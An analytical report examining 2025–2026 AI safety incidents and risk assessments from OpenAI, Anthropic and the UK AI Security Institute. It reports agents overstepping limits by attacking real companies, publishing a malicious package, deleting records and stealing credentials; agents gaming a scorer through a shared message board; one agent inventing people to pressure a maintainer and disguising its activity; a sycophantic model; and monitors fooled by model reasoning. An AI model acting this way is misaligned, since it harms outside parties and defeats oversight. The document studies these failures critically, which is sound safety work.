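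On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

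OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched the update. The model had done well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the update because of the favourable user response, and later called this "the wrong call".

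The user trial was poor evidence of whether the update was sycophantic, because people tend to enjoy flattery. Suppose OpenAI had been 90 per cent confident that the update was not seriously sycophantic, and that users would favour a sound update six times in ten and a sycophantic one nine times in ten. A favourable trial should then have lowered its confidence to about 86 per cent. If testers feel uneasy about one sound update in ten and half of all sycophantic ones, their unease should have lowered it further, to about 55 per cent. These figures are invented, but a favourable trial should lower confidence whenever users are more likely to favour a sycophantic update than a sound one.

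The trial also looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings that the update had added as a reward signal in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial even if it had become worse in other ways.

This is a fairly clear case of asymmetric handling, and OpenAI has in effect conceded it. The conclusion needs some caution because OpenAI does not say how often expert testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about all of those too, their unease was weak evidence of a problem with this one. A company that held back every release because someone had a vague misgiving would also release almost nothing.

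Besides restoring the old model, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give expert spot checks more weight in final decisions. These commitments change how OpenAI weighs evidence, so they count as argument revision as well as a system fix. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it fell short but also pointed to the difficulty of suiting 500 million people with one default personality. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised that post as thin and compared the second one to a good report on a service outage.

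The new commitments applied to launches. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so there was no upcoming launch decision where someone might have raised the team's observations from May.

### Anthropic's missing classifiers

Anthropic runs blocking classifiers, which are filters that scan conversations and stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It released its first models with these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had been off on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers.

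The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

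The chance of detection was therefore close to zero for eleven months, as it was with the invented company's gateway logs. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, did not discuss these platforms as a source of risk, so it contained no specific claim about them that anyone could check.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

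Unlike the quiet months, this search provided evidence, because it could have found misuse. The strength of that evidence depends on how many harmful conversations the model would have missed. The evidence is weakest for the red-teaming group, where staff read about one in twelve of the 378 flagged conversations. By the rule of three, finding 30 clean conversations supports only the claim that fewer than about 10 per cent of the group involved real misuse, which still allows for more than 30 cases. Anthropic also thought an attacker could have got in through a red-teaming job, which offers an innocent explanation for asking dangerous questions.

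Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, it reasons, someone building a biological weapon would need help repeatedly over weeks. But the platforms averaged more than 2,600 exchanges per person, so someone could have had many short conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, describes Anthropic's argument that it should keep customers' data for 30 days because work on a biological weapon may show up only when someone looks at many requests together. A search that judged each conversation separately could therefore miss such work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that an attacker would need sustained help, since one good answer might remove the only obstacle.

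Even so, the reassuring search result did not restore Anthropic's earlier confidence. The company wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it retrospectively revised its February risk rating. The absence of detected misuse is evidence about how much harm the gap did, but it is very little evidence about whether Anthropic's safeguards are where the company believes they are. Anthropic treated the discovery of the gap as a reason to be less confident about that. The security commentary makes a similar distinction, arguing that an eleven-month failure of a critical control, which also stopped its own logging, is not minor whatever the outcome.

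### Repairing the fault and revising the claim

The three cases differ most in how far each company's conclusions went beyond the immediate fault. In July 2026, OpenAI treated a compromised server as a server problem and still believed that the evaluations could safely continue in the same kind of environment. It questioned that belief only after the agents had harmed another company. After the sycophancy rollback, OpenAI questioned the process that had approved the model. Anthropic inferred from one wrong setting that there were probably others, even though no harm was known. Drawing such a broad conclusion is harder without known harm, because the near-miss experiments suggest that people tend to relax after such events.

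They also differ in who heard the bad news in time. The sycophancy warning reached the people deciding on the launch. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have had a warning to pass on, because the setting suppressed it. At OpenAI in 2026, the information apparently went no higher than the people who found it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses its models and safeguards, reviewed the repairs afterwards, but OpenAI does not mention the group hearing about the message board before the intrusion. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, where each level of review depended on the analysis of the level below.

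Good records made the later investigations possible. OpenAI had preserved the server's storage on 5 July and could reconstruct months of activity. Anthropic still had the text of the contractors' conversations, so it could search for misuse that its classifiers had never recorded.

In another incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this. The explanation may well be right, but it deserves little weight in a safety argument because no one can test it without a record of what the agent did.

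Anthropic also found more sources of one training error after believing it had removed almost all of them. In several training runs, a model's private reasoning had accidentally influenced its reward, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. The error affected about 5 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. A developer can reasonably treat the first such discovery as a local fault, but after several, the fact that its searches keep missing errors matters more than any single error.

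### What the companies can say in their defence

The strongest point in the companies' favour is hindsight bias. The note about a missing protein file now looks like the first sign of the intrusion at Hugging Face, but in May it was one odd file among the output of a very large number of training runs. It would be unfair to expect anyone to have predicted the intrusion from it.

It is reasonable to say that the events of 8 and 12 May look like warnings only in hindsight, because nobody seems to have noticed anything at the time. That defence is weak for the later signals. The team that saw disallowed internet access in late May could conclude from that alone that the sandbox was failing to keep agents offline, and so could the responders on 27 June. The sycophancy case falls in between, because the testers had sensed a problem without identifying it.

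Companies also receive far more alerts than people can investigate, and no developer could stop work for every one. Anthropic's system for checking its own staff's use of AI has a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to Mowshowitz, after which researchers read roughly 50 cases a week. The second stage also discards real problems, and in two of Anthropic's tests it discarded most of them. The volume of alerts and these filtering errors explain why a company might miss a signal in the first place, but they explain less about 27 June, when people had already picked out the alert, investigated it and found the message board.

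Finally, the companies published these failures themselves, though OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) shows that OpenAI was under outside pressure by 24 July. OpenAI could still have published a much vaguer report. It included the sighting in May and the advice not to stop the run in June, which are both embarrassing and would probably not have become public otherwise. Anthropic deserves more credit, since its classifier gap was not public knowledge and had caused no known harm. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's risk report, thinks the company disclosed a good deal that it did not have to.

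OpenAI has since made disclosure more routine. On 16 September it published six more cases, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In one, models had used the package server to exchange answers between separate training samples. In another, models had uploaded data to public websites without asking the user, once in October and once in January, months before the first note on the message board. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. If a reviewer overrules employees who think the company should disclose a case, they can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay details.

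OpenAI's process resembles aviation's confidential reporting system, except that pilots send their reports to an outside body. At OpenAI, the company's own staff decide what each event means and whether to tell anyone outside the company.

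## How incident reviews explained what went wrong

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during hacking tests. All three faulted both how people had set up the tests and how the models had behaved. They weighed these causes differently, and Anthropic and AISI changed their emphasis as they learned more. A fault in the set-up excuses a model only if a well-behaved model would have been just as likely to do the same.

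### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar cases involving its own Claude models. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. All three happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. No prompt listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

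In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most Python users install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that open new packages in isolation to check them, but one firm's scanner leaked its login details and the model used them to get into a live database. An internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated organisations at neighbouring network addresses. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

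Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures. In its account, the misconfiguration gave Claude access to the internet, and Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The first claim is sound, since any model would have found the connection open. The second relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. This was weak evidence, because a model looking for a reason to continue would have written much the same thing.

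By 31 August, Anthropic had partly revised its July explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said it believed. It blamed the mistake partly on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The July report came only nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, so a preliminary analysis was reasonable, but Anthropic could have said that it did not yet know why the models had attacked.

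### The evidence that changed Anthropic's mind

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, in which case signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. The test used resampling, which means returning the model to a chosen point in the transcript, changing the evidence it sees and letting it continue. In replays that began just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead about 45 per cent of the time regardless.

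This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because it depends on what the model did rather than what it claimed to believe. The belief did make some difference, however. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have stopped when it was certain that a target was real, but not when it only thought this was likely, and real systems are rarely labelled so explicitly.

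The order of events is also evidence against a simple mistake, because the model became surer that it was in a simulation after it had decided what to do. Anthropic paused the original transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. That share had dropped to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package more than a thousand actions later, even though it had seen many more signs in the meantime that the internet was real.

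In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. Bias probably accounts for only part of this gap. The copies were answering a direct question, and they had not seen the prompt, where the model was told there was no internet access. That prompt would have led even a fair-minded reader to discount some signs that the systems were real.

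Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a model's internal activity represents. In 19 per cent of the steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. These descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats them as weak evidence. The case for biased reasoning would be nearly as strong without them.

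The internal research model at first looked much better. It ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic could have cited this as evidence of good values, but it examined the favourable result as closely as an unfavourable one. It replayed the transcript from that point and found that the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the good outcome may have been luck. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time, though Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.

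Testing supported one cause outside the model. The research model had lost its assigned target when the test environment shut the machine down, and it had no approved way to give up. As this explanation predicted, when Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns of losing the target in every replay. The lack of an exit therefore explains much of this incident. It explains less about Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that it was allowed to attack it. That model attacked less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

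Anthropic has not found out why its models reason this way. In August it suspected flawed training tasks that reward cheating, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model misbehaved more severely than any public model Anthropic tested. This shows that such training can cause reckless behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents. In September, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning appeared in its training records but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic acknowledged that this counts against the idea that the tasks directly reward biased reasoning.

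### The search for more incidents

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for an upcoming investigation of the incidents by METR, an outside research organisation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

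Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful but limited check on the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four. With 95 per cent confidence, four out of four shows only that the search catches more than about 47 per cent of such incidents. This bound also assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to find as the known ones, which may not be true because Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the search.

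Incidents may be hardest to find when the model's reasoning contains a persuasive excuse. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they wrongly classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's staff had made the same mistake in July.

### OpenAI's "outlier scenario" and "warning shot"

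In its technical report of 26 August on the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI attributed the agents' misaligned behaviour to "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". These were impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models persisting for very long periods, and messages drawing other agents away from their own goals. In a blog post the same day, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because it showed that the most capable agents could now get past technical barriers unless developers properly protected against this.

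These statements are compatible. The first is about how often such an incident happens and the second is about what agents can do, and even a rare event can reveal a real ability. But calling the incident an outlier suggests that another is unlikely soon, while a warning shot is a reason to prepare for one. OpenAI mostly acted on the warning. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and a month later it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward.

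The claim that the circumstances were rare is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own findings. Impossible or effectively impossible tasks were a standing part of the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198, or about a fifth, had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents' behaviour also came at least partly from training. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. It also found that during one of the training runs that contributed to this model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

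One condition also led to another, whereas the word "confluence" suggests separate events that happened to coincide. Agents with impossible tasks kept working, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the message board that other agents had built. Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Three independent events that each have a one-in-ten chance will all occur together one time in a thousand, but a sequence in which each event makes the next one likely can be almost as common as its first step.

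OpenAI has a better argument for calling the scenario unusual: its customers do not use models in this form. In a later test, its production software and instructions reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure, possibly by a factor of more than 100. This is a good reason not to apply the incident directly to ChatGPT, but it does not support a claim that OpenAI's internal research is safe, because the incident happened there. If internal tests are too unlike ChatGPT for bad behaviour in them to count as evidence about its safety, good behaviour in them can't count either.

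Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking online for solutions, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up their board, agents had found a way to calculate the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's blog post includes much of this explanation too. The difference in motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that could already calculate them.

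Wijk and colleagues also found that 533 agents were established on the board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. Many of them had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

The outside investigators could not test whether the incident was an outlier, because they and OpenAI had agreed not to examine whether it was part of a broader pattern. The review also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first message board in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging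 Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read did come from those days.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a fair question, and the answer was yes. But it concerned an outside cause, and the list included no question about how training had contributed.

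Within these limits, the access was good. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in their data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could not replay its decisions with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

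The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that the examples the model picked out may make the agents' behavior look better than it was.

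OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than a hundred, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, and the admission makes them more credible, but readers can't tell how much milder the wording became.

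The investigation's narrow terms meant that readers had to take OpenAI's word on important matters. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI hired outside security experts, including the company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were assisting its lawyers. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by IANS, a firm that advises corporate security teams, reports its experts' complaint that OpenAI did not say what standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt. Wijk and colleagues could not answer that either, because their investigation covered only the agents' behaviour.

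Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed a broader agreement with METR, for an initial eight weeks that they can extend. The agreement covers all four incidents, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened, and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms would let METR examine whether the incidents were part of a pattern.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

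On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent working on a hacking exercise had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and found no evidence of real-world harm.

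The test conditions clearly contributed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear solvable only by going beyond its intended scope. But AISI found that some agents in other runs behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. The faulty prompts may have made the behaviour more common, but they were not necessary for it.

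AISI wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of the runs went as intended. This is true of all 122 runs together, but they covered seven models whose results differed greatly.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs was affected. If the model had made no difference, the chance of at least nine of the ten affected runs being Mythos 5 runs would have been about one in 3,000. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the calculation assumes independent runs and some agents reused accounts left behind by earlier ones. Still, every model had the same kind of internet access, so the open connection alone can't explain why one model misused it so much more often.

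AISI openly admitted some of its failings. It said it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. This admission also revised its safety argument. AISI presented the near-miss as a warning, writing that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI was easier on itself elsewhere, describing the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation" and taking credit for finding it through its own procedures. But the agents were contacting real people, so the evaluation was not controlled in the way that mattered most. They had also been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July, and general network monitoring raised the alarm only when one of them used Tor. If it hadn't, AISI might have taken longer to discover the behaviour. An evaluator would be right to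 question a developer that counted such a discovery as evidence of good monitoring.

AISI is at least looking for failures it missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour.

In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's first response focused on testing. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". By October, both organisations were putting more emphasis on the model. On 23 October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce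 the rate of attacks when AISI's researchers replayed the scenario, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. In its October assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

In both AISI's replays and Anthropic's September experiments, Mythos 5 could recognise the possible harm and often went ahead anyway. The two organisations reached this result from different incidents, so one badly configured test is unlikely to explain it. The result is mainly evidence about Mythos 5 and is weaker evidence about other models.

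The AISI incident also shows that a reassurance Anthropic gave in September painted too favourable a picture of the model. Anthropic wrote that in its own four incidents, Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. This was true of those incidents, and Anthropic said it was leaving the AISI incident for a later assessment. But AISI had already reported in August that Mythos 5 had disguised its earlier activity, and that an agent in the same tests had left public messages offering to collaborate with others.

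### Misalignment or poor security

Some commentators see these incidents mainly as security failures. IANS describes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and warning signs that staff missed. *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, by the technology analyst firm Constellation Research, argues that people can easily set models up to attack, and that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own. Its first recommendation is to restrict internet access. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the institute as responsible and the model as its tool. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, takes the opposite view of the OpenAI incident, emphasising that the models acted against their operators' intent.

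The security explanation has considerable merit. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to a server that could reach the internet. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

But better behaviour by the models would also have prevented the incidents. On OpenAI's message board, some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join in. One reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical" and concluded "We won't", according to OpenAI. These agents had the same opportunity as the ones that attacked, so poor security explains how agents reached outside systems but not why some decided to attack them.

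A claim that testing harms nobody outside the company is still false even if poor security caused the incident, because the claim also covers the people who configure the tests. A security lapse would leave a claim true only if the claim was about the model and the model had behaved well.

The choice of explanation matters more for what developers do next. Constellation Research is right to put isolation first, because engineers can close a connection far sooner than researchers can establish why a model attacks people. But it would be a mistake to stop there. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it repaired its server in early July and restarted the tests. Many useful tasks also can't be done in isolation. In AISI's test, no agent had to escape because the institute had deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download tools. Many commercial agents also need internet access.

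## What changed in the published risk assessments after the incidents

To learn whether an incident changed a company's view of its models, outsiders need dated assessments of the same risk from before and after it. Anthropic has published a series of such assessments since October 2025. They cover misalignment risk, which here means the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will tamper with those systems or the organisation's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating to "low".

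### The same rating from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. The report was written as practice for requirements that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose, and was published on 28 October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR. Most of the evidence dated from before 20 August, when Anthropic sent a draft to the reviewers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessment covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic argued that it would also hold for future models within a stated scope.

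Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with the same rating. Anthropic argued that its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. It also argued that testing had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from testing, and that it was too limited at hidden reasoning and long, complex plans to get an ambitious scheme past Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic admitted that its case against context-dependent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly only in certain narrow situations, was weaker.

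METR (2026) reviewed two versions of this report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. Anthropic's company-wide Risk Report of February 2026 repeated the four claims and the rating. It also rated three other risks: automated research ("very low"), known kinds of chemical and biological weapons ("very low but not negligible"), and novel kinds ("low risk, but with substantial uncertainty").

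Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which left it in the same category as before. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic had seen it take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of it had hidden what they were doing. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic thought these errors posed no significant risk with this model but reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable ones.

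The support for the claim about training also changed. In February, Anthropic had argued that its training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. To check this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 score each task from 0 to 100 for this risk, and none of the tasks the model managed to score got more than 18. In April, Anthropic again found no tasks that worried it for this reason. But it acknowledged that its wider check for faulty tasks had missed some before training began, and that it had not measured how well that check worked. Anthropic had therefore become less confident before any of the summer's incidents came to light.

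The April update also changed Anthropic's definition of the risk. It excluded "honest mistakes", whereas the February definition had included harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". But it broadened the definition to cover "significantly harmful" outcomes rather than only catastrophic ones.

The exclusion would have mattered in July, when Anthropic first explained its hacking incidents by saying the models had mistaken the internet for a simulation. February's definition covered that kind of mistake, but April's did not. Anthropic wrote the April definition months before it knew about the incidents, so it wasn't making an excuse for them. But if it had kept its July explanation and applied the definition strictly, attacks on real companies would not have affected the misalignment rating.

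Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected it. Anthropic had originally written that it needed to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low, and that "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so". In the corrected version, it claimed an achievable path only to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of misalignment already found in Mythos Preview. It also clarified that a red-teaming exercise had tested one key component of its training monitors, not the whole system.

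Both corrections made the document less reassuring. Anthropic recorded them in a dated changelog, as a developer should when it narrows a claim, and left the rating unchanged. Keeping the rating is defensible if the people who chose it already knew what the exercise had tested, but anyone who had relied on the first version had reason to become less confident.

### A clean record as evidence

From Opus 4.6 onwards, Anthropic counted the good behaviour of earlier models as evidence about new ones. People had used the earlier models widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. If those models had been pursuing harmful goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, and it had seen none. It concluded that its training tends to produce models without such goals, and that a new model trained in a similar way probably lacks them too.

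Anthropic was fairly careful about the limits of this argument. In the Opus 4.6 report, it wrote that the argument works only when the new model is similar to its predecessor and not dramatically more capable, so it can't show that all future models will be safe. In April, Anthropic gave the argument less weight because the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than earlier ones. It also recognised that a misaligned model might hold back to avoid getting caught, which would also produce a clean record. It thought this very unlikely without an earlier failure that gave warning.

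A clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a misaligned model is more likely to be able to hide its misbehaviour. Suppose a well-behaved model always leaves a clean record, a misaligned model that can't hide its misbehaviour leaves one 10 per cent of the time, and a misaligned model that can hide it always leaves one. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a misaligned model could hide its misbehaviour, the probability that it leaves a clean record is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.145. A clean record is then about 6.9 times as likely from a well-behaved model as from a misaligned one. If the chance is 50 per cent, a clean record is only about 1.8 times as likely.

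More months of good behaviour raise the likelihood ratio, but never above 1 divided by the chance that a misaligned model could hide. That limit is 20 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The record is also short because a claim about what Anthropic's training tends to produce is a claim about models, so each model counts as one trial, even if it has had a billion conversations. If ten successive models had no harmful goals, and any such goals would certainly have come to light, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of models with harmful goals would still be about 26 per cent. Similarity between models might justify more confidence, but it also makes the ten trials less independent.

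*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a hacking test in January 2026, and that Anthropic found the transcript only in August. Anthropic's February and April assessments therefore cited a lack of warning signs when the company already had one in its files. The attack does not refute those assessments, because they referred to released models and coherent harmful goals, while the attack came from an unreleased version trying to complete an exercise. But a lack of observed warning signs is good evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed any that existed, and it had missed an undisguised attack for about seven months.

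The August 2026 Risk Report still lists experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking that Anthropic's models have no severe misalignment that is both widespread and undetected. The others are experience with deliberately training misaligned models, a review of the training process, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic judged such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the four, and "very unlikely" overall.

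Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. For example, four pieces with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 81. But if the models could hide their misalignment, the clean record and the alignment tests would both lose their value, and the combined ratio would fall to 9. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

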